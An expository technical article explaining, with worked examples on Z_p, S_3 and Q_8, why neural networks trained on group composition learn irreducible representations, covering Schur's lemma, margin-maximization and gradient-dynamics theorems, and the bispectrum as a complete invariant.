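# Why neural networks learn irreducible representations: theorems from invariance, margin maximization and gradient dynamics

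## Groups, irreducible representations and the features found in trained networks

Group composition is the task of finding the product ab of two elements a and b of a finite group. The most familiar case is addition modulo a number. Since about 2022, researchers have trained small neural networks on this task, partly because every question and answer fits into one table, and partly because mathematicians worked out the structure of finite groups long ago, which gives researchers something to compare the trained weights with. The weights of networks that learn modular addition contain sine and cosine waves, while those of networks that learn other groups contain the entries of particular matrices, the group's irreducible representations. The networks learn these patterns even though the training data consist only of pairs of labels and their products, and the architecture has no waves or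 representations built in. Since 2023, several teams have proved theorems that derive these weights from quite different premises.

### Two groups: Z_p and S_3

A finite group is a finite set with a product that combines any two elements a and b into an element ab of the set. The product is associative, so (ab)c = a(bc). The group has an identity element e, with ea = ae = a for every a, and every a has an inverse a⁻¹, with aa⁻¹ = a⁻¹a = e. The order of the factors can matter. A group in which ab = ba for all a and b is called commutative, or Abelian.

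The group Z_p consists of the numbers 0, 1, …, p − 1, with addition modulo p as the group operation. In Z_12, addition works like adding hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. The identity is 0, and the inverse of 5 is 7. Z_p is commutative for every p.

S_3 consists of the six permutations of three objects. If the objects are the corners of an equilateral triangle, numbered 1, 2, 3 anticlockwise, each permutation is a symmetry of the triangle. Let r be the rotation by 120 degrees that carries corner 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and let s be the reflection that fixes corner 1 and swaps 2 and 3. The six elements are the identity e, r, r², s, rs and r²s, where rs means "first s, then r". The order matters because rs swaps corners 1 and 2, while sr swaps corners 1 and 3.

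### Representations, irreps and characters

A representation of a group G is a map ρ from the elements of G to invertible d × d matrices that turns the group product into the matrix product: ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b). The number d is its dimension. (Machine-learning writers also use "representation" for a network's internal activity, which is an unrelated sense of the word.)

The obvious representation of S_3 uses the 3 × 3 permutation matrices, which shuffle the coordinates of a vector. Every shuffle fixes the vector (1, 1, 1) and maps the plane of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero to itself. So in a basis made of (1, 1, 1) and two vectors from that plane, each of the six matrices has a 1 × 1 block, always equal to 1, and a 2 × 2 block. A representation is irreducible, or an irrep, if the only subspaces that all its matrices map to themselves are zero and the whole space. By Maschke's theorem,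 every representation of a finite group can be put in block form with an irrep in each block.

S_3 has exactly three. The trivial irrep sends every element to the number 1. The sign irrep sends rotations to 1 and reflections to −1. The third, the standard irrep ρ, is the 2 × 2 block from above, and it simply records how each symmetry moves the plane of the triangle. If corner 1 lies on the horizontal axis, its four entries are these:

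| Element | Effect on the corners | Trivial | Sign | ρ₁₁ | ρ₁₂ | ρ₂₁ | ρ₂₂ | Trace of ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| r | 1→2→3→1 | 1 | 1 | −1/2 | −√3/2 | √3/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| r² | 1→3→2→1 | 1 | 1 | −1/2 | √3/2 | −√3/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| s | swaps 2 and 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| rs | swaps 1 and 2 | 1 | −1 | −1/2 | √3/2 | √3/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
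| r²s | swaps 1 and 3 | 1 | −1 | −1/2 | −√3/2 | −√3/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The last column is the character of ρ. The character χ of a representation is the function that sends each group element to the trace of its matrix, the sum of the diagonal entries. Characters do not depend on the choice of basis, and they are useful for computation because their real part is largest at the identity. To see why, let |G| be the number of elements in the group. Raising ρ(g) to the power |G| gives the identity matrix, so every eigenvalue of ρ(g) is a root of unity and has real part at most 1. The trace is the sum of the d eigenvalues, so its real part is at most d, and it reaches d only if ρ(g) is the identity matrix.

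For inputs a and b, a candidate answer c can be scored by χ(abc⁻¹). When c = ab, abc⁻¹ is the identity, so the correct answer receives the highest score. Other answers can tie with it if the representation sends several elements to the identity matrix. The sign irrep of S_3 gives the top score to three of the six candidates, while the standard irrep, whose six matrices all differ, gives it only to the correct answer.

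The irreps of Z_p are simpler. Over the complex numbers there are p of them, all one-dimensional, given by ρ_k(g) = e^(2πikg/p) for k = 0, …, p − 1. The frequency k counts how many times the values go round the unit circle as g runs from 0 to p − 1. The networks have real weights, and over the real numbers each pair of nonzero frequencies k and p − k combines into one 2 × 2 rotation by the angle 2πkg/p, with character 2cos(2πkg/p). For odd p, the real irreps are therefore the trivial one and (p − 1)/2 rotations. A sine wave of a given frequency on Z_p is thus a matrix entry of an irrep, just as the columns of the table above are.

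### The group Fourier transform

A list of |G| numbers, one for each group element, is a function on the group. The group Fourier transform rewrites such a function in terms of irreps. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, define it for a function x on G as

x̂(ρ) = Σ ρ(g)† x(g), with the sum over all g in G,

where ρ runs through the complex irreps in unitary form (matrices that preserve length, a form every representation of a finite group can take) and † denotes the conjugate transpose. Each irrep of dimension d receives one d × d matrix of coefficients.

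For Z_p every complex irrep is one-dimensional, and the formula becomes x̂(k) = Σ e^(−2πikg/p) x(g), which is the ordinary discrete Fourier transform. For a non-commutative group some coefficients are matrices. Their entries still total |G|, because the squares of the dimensions of the complex irreps add up to |G|. The six-dimensional space of functions on S_3 splits as 1 + 1 + 4, with one dimension for the trivial irrep, one for the sign irrep, and four for the entries of the standard irrep. Z_6 also has six elements, but its function space splits as 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.

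The six columns of the table from "Trivial" to "ρ₂₂" form an orthogonal basis for this space. As an example, we can decompose the function that equals 1 for the permutations that keep corner 1 in place (e and s) and 0 for the other four. Its coefficient is 1 + 1 = 2 at the trivial irrep and 1 − 1 = 0 at the sign irrep. At the standard irrep, the coefficient is the sum of the matrices for e and s, which has a 2 in the upper left corner and zeros elsewhere. The inverse transform gives the function as 1/3 + (2/3)ρ₁₁, which can be checked against the ρ₁₁ column.

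By Plancherel's theorem, the transform also preserves squared length, up to a fixed weighting. The squared length of x equals 1/|G| times the sum, over irreps, of d times the sum of the squared absolute values of the entries of x̂(ρ). We can therefore measure how much of a weight vector's squared length lies in one irrep, say 93%. A vector with a single 1 at position g and zeros elsewhere has the coefficient ρ(g)† at every irrep, so every irrep holds a share of its squared length. In S_3 the three shares are 1/6, 1/6 and 4/6, in proportion to d².

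### The composition task and the quadratic network

In the group composition task, a network receives a pair (a, b) and must output the product ab. Each input is a one-hot vector of |G| entries, with a 1 in the element's position and 0 elsewhere. This encoding does not indicate which elements are neighbours or inverses of each other. The network outputs a score for each of the |G| candidates c, and its answer is the candidate with the highest score. There are |G|² possible input pairs, or 36 for S_3 and 12,769 for Z_113.

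Most of the theorems concern a deliberately plain architecture, the two-layer quadratic network. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, write the output of one neuron as

(u_a + v_b)² w.

Each neuron has three weight vectors, u, v and w, with |G| entries each. For inputs a and b, it adds entry a of u to entry b of v, squares the sum and multiplies w by the result. The network's score for candidate c is the sum of (u_a + v_b)² w_c over all neurons. The left and right inputs need separate vectors because ab and ba may differ. Each vector is a function on the group, so the group Fourier transform applies to it directly. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies nearly the same network, with an extra scale factor on each neuron, and cites earlier work on modular addition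 in which networks with other activations learned the same features.

The square makes the two inputs interact, because it expands to u_a² + v_b² + 2u_a v_b, where only the last term depends on both. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues prove that no linear map can solve the task.

In Z_p it is easy to see how such neurons could help. Suppose u, v and w are cosine waves of the same frequency k, with angles α = 2πka/p, β = 2πkb/p and γ = 2πkc/p. The joint term is then

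2 cos α cos β cos γ = ½ [cos(α + β − γ) + cos(α + β + γ) + cos(α − β + γ) + cos(−α + β + γ)].

The first of the four terms depends only on a + b − c and peaks at the right answer. The other three terms and the two squares are unwanted, but a group of neurons can cancel them if their waves have different phase shifts. As long as the shifts of u and v add up to the shift of w, the first term is the same in every neuron, while the unwanted terms vary and average to zero across the group.

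The network could also solve the task in other ways. Morwani and colleagues construct weights that spread over many frequencies and still let the same quadratic network answer every pair correctly. The much more orderly solution that training finds therefore needs an explanation.

### What trained networks contain

This line of work started with an observation in a different, more complicated network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible input pairs. The network first fitted those pairs and failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer the unseen pairs correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

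A Fourier transform of the network's weights showed that, of 56 possible frequencies, the table that turns input numbers into vectors had appreciable size at only six. The later parts of the network made significant use of five (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). In the reconstructed computation, the network maps a and b to the sines and cosines of 2πka/p and 2πkb/p. It then multiplies and adds these, following the trigonometric addition formulas, to obtain the sine and cosine of 2πk(a + b)/p. The last layer combines the results with the sine and cosine of 2πkc/p to get cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), and sums this over the five frequencies to give the score for c. Since a cosine is largest at angle zero, the score is largest at c = a + b modulo p.

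One frequency would be enough in principle, because 113 is prime and only the correct c makes the angle a whole number of turns. But the second-best answer would score almost as high. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gives an angle of 112/113 of a turn, whose cosine is 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. When the cosines for all five frequencies are added with equal weights, the wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the correct answer scores 5.

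Nanda and colleagues tested the account in several ways. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores for all pairs and all candidates, about 1.4 million numbers. Replacing the scores with that sum lowered the loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Deleting the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while deleting the others improved it slightly. These interventions are stronger evidence than the periodic patterns alone, because a network could contain waves it doesn't use.

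The sine waves recur, but the number of frequencies varies with the architecture. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports three to eight frequencies in the transformers of Nanda and colleagues. It also reports that simpler one-layer networks without attention, when adding modulo n, used about n/2 frequencies, which is all that are available.

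Within weeks, *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the account from waves to irreps. It identified the cosine score as the character χ(abc⁻¹) for Z_p and reported irreps in networks trained on permutation groups and other non-commutative groups. Networks also learn multiplication modulo a prime p, but their weights look dense under the ordinary Fourier transform, with all frequencies present, because that transform is for addition modulo p. The nonzero numbers modulo p form a group under multiplication that is isomorphic to Z_(p−1). Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 run through 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, so multiplying two nonzero numbers means adding their exponents modulo 6. A more recent workshop paper, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), found that the weights are sparse when expanded in the characters of this multiplicative group, and that the neurons cluster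 by frequency.

### Three kinds of explanation

The theorems that account for all this fall into three families.

Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, prove that, under certain algebraic conditions, any network whose output stays the same when a finite group acts on its input must have weights that equal the group's irreps up to a linear transformation. Morwani and colleagues prove that, among weights of a fixed size, those with the largest margin have a single irrep in each neuron. The margin is the smallest gap, over all inputs, between the scores of the correct answer and the best wrong one. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, and separately He and colleagues, show how gradient descent drives each neuron towards a single irrep.

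These results depend on training to different degrees. The invariance theorem applies to any network that meets its conditions, regardless of the data, loss or training procedure. The margin theorem identifies which weights, among all those of the same size, have the largest margin. A separate result connects it to training by showing that the best weights under very weak regularization (a small penalty on their size) approach the largest margin. This leaves open whether gradient descent finds the best weights. The results on gradient dynamics follow the weights from their starting values, so they can also show which irreps appear first, but they require assumptions about the starting point and the loss.

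For addition modulo a prime, the margin theorem requires every nonzero frequency to appear in at least one neuron, but the transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues used only five frequencies.

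## Schur's lemma and the splitting of the learning problem by representation

The proofs about margins and the proofs about gradient descent both sum a single neuron's contribution to the correct answer's score over all pairs (a, b). Schur's lemma, a result about matrices that commute with a group representation, implies that this sum splits into one term for each irrep.

### Schur's lemma

Let ρ and σ be complex irreps of a finite group G, and let T be a matrix with Tρ(g) = σ(g)T for every g in G. Schur's lemma has two parts:

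- If T is not zero, then T is invertible, so ρ and σ are the same irrep up to a change of basis.
- If ρ and σ are the same irrep, written with the same matrices, then T is a multiple of the identity matrix.

To prove the first part, suppose that Tx = 0. Then Tρ(g)x = σ(g)Tx = 0, so every ρ(g) maps the kernel of T (the vectors that T sends to zero) into itself. Because ρ is irreducible, the kernel is either zero or the whole space. Since σ(g)Tx = Tρ(g)x for every x, every σ(g) also maps the image of T into itself, and because σ is irreducible, the image is either zero or the whole space. If T is nonzero, its kernel must be zero and its image the whole space, so T is invertible.

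For the second part, T has an eigenvalue λ because it is a complex square matrix. The matrix T − λI still commutes with every ρ(g), but it is not invertible. By the first part it must be zero, so T = λI.

The eigenvalue step needs complex numbers, and over the real numbers the second part of the lemma can fail. For example, the 2 × 2 rotations that make up a real irrep of Z_5 all commute, but a rotation by 72 degrees is not a multiple of the identity. Because network weights are real, this failure causes a factor of √2 in the values derived below.

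### Orthogonality relations

Schur's lemma is only useful if a commuting matrix T is at hand, and averaging over the group produces one. Take unitary irreps ρ and σ and any matrix M of the right shape, and set

T = (1/|G|) Σ σ(g) M ρ(g)†, with the sum over all g in G.

Multiplying by σ(h) on the left and ρ(h)† on the right only reorders the sum, so σ(h)Tρ(h)† = T, which is the same as σ(h)T = Tρ(h). By Schur's lemma, T is zero if ρ and σ are different irreps. If they are the same, T = λI, and since T has the same trace as M, λ must be tr(M)/d. Now let M have a single 1 in row j and column l and zeros elsewhere. Reading off entry (i, k) of T gives the orthogonality relations, in which a bar stands for the complex conjugate:

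Σ σ_ij(g) ρ̄_kl(g) = |G|/d if σ = ρ, i = k and j = l, and 0 in every other case.

In the table for S_3 in the previous section, for example, the squares of the entries in column ρ₁₁ add up to 3, which is 6/2, and the row-by-row products of columns ρ₁₁ and ρ₂₂ add up to 0.

Once each matrix entry is multiplied by √(d/|G|), the entries of all the irreps form an orthonormal set of functions on G. There are Σd² = |G| of them, enough for a basis, so the group Fourier transform can be inverted. Plancherel's theorem also follows, in a slightly more general form than before. For real functions x and y with Fourier coefficients X and Y at each irrep,

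Σ x(g) y(g) = (1/|G|) Σ d tr(X†Y),

where the left sum runs over the group and the right sum over the irreps.

### Linear maps that commute with the group

The group acts on functions by translation, with h sending w to the function g ↦ w(h⁻¹g). This changes the Fourier coefficient at ρ from W to Wρ(h)†. Each row of W therefore transforms separately, and the d rows give d copies of the same irrep, the conjugate of ρ.

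Let L be a linear map on functions that commutes with every translation. The part of L that maps one row to another also commutes with the group. By Schur's lemma, this part is zero if the rows belong to different irreps and a scalar multiple of the identity if they belong to the same one. L can therefore only form linear combinations of the rows of W, which means multiplying W from the left by a d × d matrix. In the Fourier basis, the matrix of L is block-diagonal, with separate blocks for different irreps. For functions on S_3, commuting with translations reduces the number of free entries in L from 36 to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

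For example, let L replace the value of w at each a with its value at as, where s is the reflection in S_3. L leaves the trivial coefficient unchanged, multiplies the sign coefficient by −1, and multiplies the 2 × 2 coefficient from the left by ρ(s), which reverses the sign of its second row. For Z_p, every block is a single number, the commuting maps are the circular convolutions, and block-diagonalization is the fact that the Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication.

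### The three-way product

The part of a quadratic neuron that depends on both inputs is the joint term 2u_a v_b w_c. For the correct answer c = ab, its sum over all pairs is twice

S(u, v, w) = Σ u(a) v(b) w(ab), with the sum over all a and b in G.

Hold v fixed and define a linear map L_v by (L_v w)(a) = Σ v(b) w(ab), summing over b. Translations multiply the argument a from the left and b multiplies it from the right, so L_v commutes with every translation and is block-diagonal. Writing c = ab and collecting the terms in b and c separately shows what the block is:

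(Σ v(b) ρ(b)) (Σ ρ(c)† w(c)) = V†W.

Since S(u, v, w) is the sum of u(a) times (L_v w)(a), Plancherel's theorem gives the identity

Σ u(a) v(b) w(ab) = (1/|G|) Σ d tr(U†V†W),

where the right-hand sum runs over the complex irreps. To check it, let u, v and w each have a 1 at the identity element and zeros elsewhere. The left side is 1. All Fourier coefficients are identity matrices, so the right side is (1/|G|) Σ d², which is also 1.

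In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti and colleagues prove a version for any number of inputs by repeating the convolution step, one input at a time. Morwani and colleagues prove the two-input case by expanding the weights in matrix entries and cancelling terms with the orthogonality relations. In the analysis by He and colleagues, gradient flow increases an "energy", which is the same sum without the trivial irrep and with a different scaling.

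Symmetry alone ensures that no term on the right-hand side combines coefficients from different irreps. But the identity holds whether a neuron's weights spread over every irrep or lie in only one, so it does not yet explain why trained neurons' weights appear to lie in only one.

### Why one neuron takes one irrep

The explanation is the number of factors. With two factors, the sum Σ u(g)w(g), where u and w have length 1, is at most 1. It equals 1 whenever u = w, no matter how u is distributed over the irreps, so a single frequency does as well as an even mixture of fifty.

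With three factors, mixing irreps lowers the value. Suppose that u, v and w have length 1 and that each has half of its squared length in one irrep and half in another. The part of each vector in a given irrep then has length 1/√2, so the product of the three parts is (1/√2)³, or about 0.35, times what it would be if the full vectors lay in that irrep. If the two irreps are equally good, their contributions add up to about 0.71 of the unmixed value. An even split over n equally good irreps gives 1/√n of it.

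The general argument takes only a few lines. Let K_ρ be the largest value of S for unit vectors that lie entirely in ρ (together with its conjugate, since a real vector cannot have one without the other). If u, v and w have shares p_ρ, q_ρ and r_ρ of their squared lengths in ρ, then

S(u, v, w) ≤ Σ K_ρ √(p_ρ q_ρ r_ρ).

Let K be the largest of the K_ρ. Each r_ρ is at most 1, and Σ √(p_ρ q_ρ) is at most 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so S is at most K. For S to equal K, r_ρ must be 1 wherever p_ρ and q_ρ are both nonzero. Only one irrep can satisfy this, because the shares of w add up to 1. Then u, v and w must all lie entirely in that irrep.

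The published proofs limit the weights slightly differently. He et al. fix the length of each of the three vectors at 1. Morwani et al. limit the combined squared length of the three, and in the best neuron each vector has a third of that total. Compared with the first limit, the second multiplies every K_ρ by the same constant, about 0.19, so their order doesn't change.

The penalty for splitting grows with the number of inputs. For a sequence of k group elements, the corresponding product has k + 1 factors, and splitting evenly over n equally good irreps reduces the product by a factor of n^((k−1)/2). When k = 1, this is the two-way product, and there is no penalty.

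The difference matters most when irreps tie for the largest weight. If one irrep had the largest weight, a two-way product would also reach its maximum in that irrep, but in a tie any mixture of the tied irreps would do equally well. For addition modulo an odd prime, all nonzero frequencies tie, so a two-way product could not explain why neurons have a single frequency.

### The best value for each irrep

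The remaining step is to calculate K_ρ. Suppose first that ρ can be written with real matrices. The Fourier coefficients U, V and W of real weights are then real too, and Plancherel's theorem turns the condition that u has length 1 into ‖U‖ = √(|G|/d), where ‖U‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The trace tr(U†V†W) is the inner product of the matrices VU and W, entry by entry, so it is at most ‖VU‖ ‖W‖, and ‖VU‖ is at most ‖V‖ ‖U‖. Altogether,

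S ≤ (d/|G|) · (|G|/d)^(3/2) = √(|G|/d).

For nonzero matrices, ‖VU‖ equals ‖V‖ ‖U‖ only when both have rank one (all rows of each matrix are multiples of a single row) and their directions match. W must then be a positive multiple of VU. So the best neuron uses only a rank-one piece of the d × d coefficient matrix. He and colleagues prove that gradient flow on an approximation of the loss also leads to rank-one coefficients.

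Many irreps have complex entries that no change of basis makes real. If such an irrep ρ also differs from its conjugate ρ̄, every real weight vector has equal squared lengths in the two. The condition on u becomes ‖U‖ = √(|G|/(2d)), the two irreps contribute equally to S, and the bound is √(|G|/(2d)), again reached with rank-one coefficients. The loss of a factor of √2 is the mixing penalty from before, since real weights are forced to split between ρ and ρ̄. Both cases fit the formula

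K_ρ = √(|G|/(C d)),

with C = 1 for irreps realizable by real matrices and C = 2 for complex ones. The factor 1/√(C d) appears in all three papers, though Morwani and colleagues only need C = 1 because their theorem covers groups whose irreps are all real.

A third type of irrep is equivalent to its conjugate but still cannot be written with real matrices. The smallest example is the two-dimensional irrep of the quaternion group Q_8, whose eight elements are ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k. For real weights, the coefficient matrix of such an irrep has even rank, so it cannot have rank one. Its singular values come in equal pairs, which lowers the bound on ‖VU‖ by a factor of √2. The best value is again √(|G|/(2d)), but with rank-two coefficients. Marchetti and colleagues set C = 1 for every irrep equivalent to its conjugate. On Q_8 their rule would give a best value of 2 for the two-dimensional irrep,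 whereas real weights can reach only 1.41. Claims that the coefficients have rank one for all finite groups therefore need an exception for irreps of this type.

The table gives the best values for several groups. For their main experiments, He and colleagues used the group with 21 elements, which combines a rotation of order 7 with one of order 3.

| Group | Non-trivial irrep | d | C | Best value |
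|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z_5 | any nonzero frequency | 1 | 2 | 1.58 |
| Z_6 | frequency 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.45 |
| Z_6 | frequencies 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.73 |
| S_3 | sign | 1 | 1 | 2.45 |
| S_3 | standard | 2 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Q_8 | the three one-dimensional irreps | 1 | 1 | 2.83 |
| Q_8 | two-dimensional | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 21 elements | one-dimensional pair | 1 | 2 | 3.24 |
| 21 elements | three-dimensional pair | 3 | 2 | 1.87 |

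For Z_5, let u, v and w all be the cosine √(2/5) cos(2πa/5), which has length 1. The sum of u(a)v(b)w(a + b) over all 25 pairs (a, b) is then (2/5)^(3/2) · 25/4 ≈ 1.58. Frequency 2 gives the same value. A neuron whose three vectors each split their squared length evenly between the two frequencies reaches at most 1.12.

In S_3, the sign irrep gives the largest total because every pair (a, b) contributes the same positive amount. With u = v = w = sign/√6, the product sign(a) sign(b) sign(ab) is always 1, so the 36 pairs add up to 36/6^(3/2) = 2.45. For the standard irrep, the choice u = v = w = ρ₁₁/√3 has rank-one coefficients and reaches 9/3^(3/2) = 1.73, but some pairs contribute negative amounts. When a and b are both the rotation r, for instance, the product ρ₁₁(r) ρ₁₁(r) ρ₁₁(r²) is −1/8. The character of the standard irrep, scaled to length 1, reaches only 1.22. Its coefficient matrix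 is a multiple of the identity and so has rank two.

Judged only by this sum, the best neuron for S_3 is a sign neuron, but sign neurons alone cannot identify the product ab. Morwani and colleagues face the same problem. If every wrong answer counts equally in the average margin, their optimal neurons for a permutation group all use the sign irrep. Their proof therefore weights the wrong answers unequally so that all non-trivial irreps give the same weighted average margin.

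The best value also does not settle where training ends up, because a lower peak can still be a peak. Suppose that u, v and w each have a fraction t of their squared length in the sign irrep and the rest in the standard one, arranged as favourably as possible. The value is then

√6 t^(3/2) + √3 (1 − t)^(3/2).

This is 1.73 at t = 0, falls to 1.41 at t = 1/3, and rises to 2.45 at t = 1. Moving uphill from any t below 1/3 leads back to the standard irrep. A random vector has, on average, four times as much squared length in the standard irrep as in the sign irrep, which corresponds to t = 1/5. This calculation covers only one line through the space of weights, and real starting weights are not arranged favourably. Its result agrees in direction with the experiments of He and colleagues on S_4, the permutations of four objects, in which a larger share of the neurons learned higher-dimensional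 irreps despite those irreps' lower best values.

### Why the trivial irrep has to be removed

The table leaves out the trivial irrep. It has d = 1 and C = 1, so its best value is √|G|. For Z_5 that is 2.24, above the 1.58 of the other frequencies, and for S_3 it ties with the sign irrep. The neuron that reaches this value has constant vectors u, v and w. It raises every candidate answer's score by the same amount, so it doesn't help solve the task. Maximizing S alone would select this neuron for Z_5.

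Making w sum to zero fixes this, because it sets w's coefficient at the trivial irrep to zero and removes that term from the identity. It also removes the squared terms in (u_a + v_b)². The sum of u_a² w_ab over all b is u_a² times the sum of all entries of w, which is zero, and the same holds for v_b² w_ab summed over all a. The neuron's total contribution to the correct answers is therefore exactly 2S(u, v, w), so the three-factor calculation covers the whole neuron rather than just its joint term.

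Whether this condition has to be imposed depends on the loss. A network trained with squared error must reproduce the target vector, including any constant added to all its entries. Marchetti and colleagues' network has no bias term that could supply this constant, so they require the vector encoding the group elements to have mean zero. For a one-hot vector, this means subtracting 1/|G| from every entry.

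Classification losses remove the constant by themselves. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so adding the same number to all scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding a constant to every entry of w raises all |G| scores for a given pair equally and therefore doesn't change the loss. For small scores, He and colleagues approximate the cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, added up over all pairs) by a constant minus the correct answer's score plus the average score of all candidates. Subtracting that average has the same effect as subtracting the mean of w. Margins also cancel any constant shared by all candidates, because they subtract the score of a wrong answer, or a weighted average of several, from the score of the correct one.

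## The bispectrum and networks that learn it

Networks also learn irreps when trained to recognize that two signals differ only by a transformation from some group, such as an image and a shifted copy of it. This task involves no multiplication of group elements. In *Bispectral Neural Networks*, Sanborn, Shewmake and colleagues (2022) trained a network to do this in which every output is a product of three factors, each linear in the input. They took this form from the bispectrum, a description of a signal that stays the same when the signal is shifted and keeps information that the simpler power spectrum discards. Statisticians studying random processes developed the bispectrum in the mid-20th century and used it to measure how far a signal departs from Gaussian statistics.

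### What the power spectrum leaves out

Let f be a real signal on Z_n, which is a list of n numbers arranged in a ring. The orbit of f is the set of all its shifted copies. An invariant is a function that takes the same value on every signal in an orbit. A complete invariant also takes different values on different orbits, so it discards only the signal's position.

Shifting f by t places multiplies its Fourier coefficient f̂(k) by e^(−2πikt/n), a number of absolute value 1. The power spectrum, the list of the squared absolute values |f̂(k)|², is therefore invariant, but it is not complete. Take two signals on Z_8, each with four 1s and four 0s. Signal x has its 1s at positions 0, 1, 3 and 4, and signal y has them at positions 0, 1, 2 and 5. No shift or reflection turns x into y, because y has three 1s in a row and x never has more than two. Their power spectra are nevertheless equal:

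| Frequency k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x̂(k) | 4 | −√2 i | 2 | −√2 i | 0 |
| ŷ(k) | 4 | 1 − i | −2i | 1 + i | 0 |
| Squared absolute value, both signals | 16 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The values at frequencies 5, 6 and 7 are the complex conjugates of those at 3, 2 and 1. The two power spectra agree because the power spectrum is the Fourier transform of the autocorrelation Σ f(g) f(g + s), which here counts the pairs of 1s s places apart. Both signals have two pairs at distance 1, one at distance 2, two at distance 3 and one at distance 4. They differ only in the phases (the angles) of their Fourier coefficients, which the power spectrum discards.

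The power spectrum can also fail to distinguish three-dimensional shapes. Kakarala (2012), in *The bispectrum as a source of phase-sensitive invariants for Fourier descriptors*, describes an experiment on a computer model of a hand and its mirror image. No rotation turns a left hand into a right one, but the rotation-invariant power spectra of the two shapes agreed to machine precision.

### Three coefficients instead of two

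The bispectrum of f has one entry for each pair of frequencies k and m:

B(k, m) = f̂(k) f̂(m) f̂(k + m)†,

with k + m taken modulo n. For a single number, † means the complex conjugate. After a shift by t, the entry becomes

e^(−2πikt/n) f̂(k) · e^(−2πimt/n) f̂(m) · e^(2πi(k+m)t/n) f̂(k + m)†
= e^(2πi(−k−m+k+m)t/n) · f̂(k) f̂(m) f̂(k + m)†
= B(k, m).

The shift cancels, but the relative phases of the three coefficients remain. For the signals above, B(1, 1) is (−√2 i)² · 2 = −4 for x and (1 − i)² · 2i = 4 for y, so this entry alone distinguishes them.

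The bispectrum is the Fourier transform, in both s and t, of the triple correlation Σ f(g) f(g + s) f(g + t). For a signal made of 1s and 0s, this sum counts the triples of 1s at positions g, g + s and g + t. At s = 1 and t = 2 it counts runs of three 1s, and y has one such run while x has none. On a general finite group, the triple correlation of a real function is Σ f(g) f(gg₁) f(gg₂). Replacing f(g) by f(hg) only reorders the sum, so the triple correlation is invariant.

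For a non-commutative group the Fourier coefficients are matrices, and frequencies can no longer simply be added. The tensor product of two irreps plays the part of the sum k + m. It sends g to ρ(g) ⊗ σ(g), the matrix of all products of an entry of ρ(g) with an entry of σ(g). This is again a representation, usually a reducible one, and a fixed unitary matrix C, the Clebsch–Gordan matrix, brings it into block form:

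ρ(g) ⊗ σ(g) = C [⊕ ω(g)] C†.

Here ω runs over the irreps contained in the product, and ⊕ places their matrices along the diagonal. For Z_n there is one block, the irrep of frequency k + m. For S_3, the tensor product of the standard irrep with itself is a 4 × 4 representation that contains the trivial, the sign and the standard irrep once each. Kakarala derives the general bispectrum for all compact groups, a class that contains every finite group as well as continuous ones such as the rotations of space:

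B(ρ, σ) = [f̂(ρ) ⊗ f̂(σ)] C [⊕ f̂(ω)†] C†.

Invariance follows as before. Translating f by h multiplies f̂(ρ) on the right by ρ(h)†, so the first bracket gains the factor (ρ(h) ⊗ σ(h))† on its right. Each f̂(ω)† gains the factor ω(h) on its left, and by the block formula these factors combine into ρ(h) ⊗ σ(h). The two factors are adjacent, so they cancel.

Kakarala reports that the bispectra of the two hands were complex conjugates of each other and clearly different. In a recognition test on 907 randomly rotated shapes with 10% noise, 75% of matches were correct with the power spectrum and 86% with the bispectrum, using spherical frequencies up to degree 7.

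### Completeness and how to recover the signal

Kakarala's completeness theorem applies to a function r on a compact group G whose Fourier coefficients are all invertible matrices. If another function s has the same bispectrum as r, then there is an element x of G with s(g) = r(xg) for every g. When G is commutative, the condition on r means that no Fourier coefficient is zero.

For real functions the proof runs as follows. The entry for the trivial irrep paired with itself is the cube of the sum of all values, so r and s have the same sum. The entry for the trivial irrep paired with ρ then gives r̂(ρ) r̂(ρ)† = ŝ(ρ) ŝ(ρ)†, which implies ŝ(ρ) = r̂(ρ) U(ρ) for some unitary matrix U(ρ). Substitute this into the remaining entries and cancel the coefficients of r, which is possible because they are invertible. What is left is

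U(ρ) ⊗ U(σ) = C [⊕ U(ω)] C†.

So the matrices U(ρ) obey the same product rule as the irreps. By Tannaka–Krein duality, any such family comes from a single group element x, with U(ρ) = ρ(x) for every ρ. Therefore s is a translate of r.

On Z_n the recovery is an explicit calculation. The entry B(0, 0) gives f̂(0), and B(0, 1) = f̂(0)|f̂(1)|² gives the size of f̂(1). Once the phase of f̂(1) is chosen, the other coefficients follow one at a time:

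f̂(k + 1) = (B(1, k) / (f̂(1) f̂(k)))†.

For a real signal, the last coefficient f̂(n − 1) must equal the conjugate of f̂(1). Exactly n choices of phase satisfy this, and they correspond to the n shifts of the signal.

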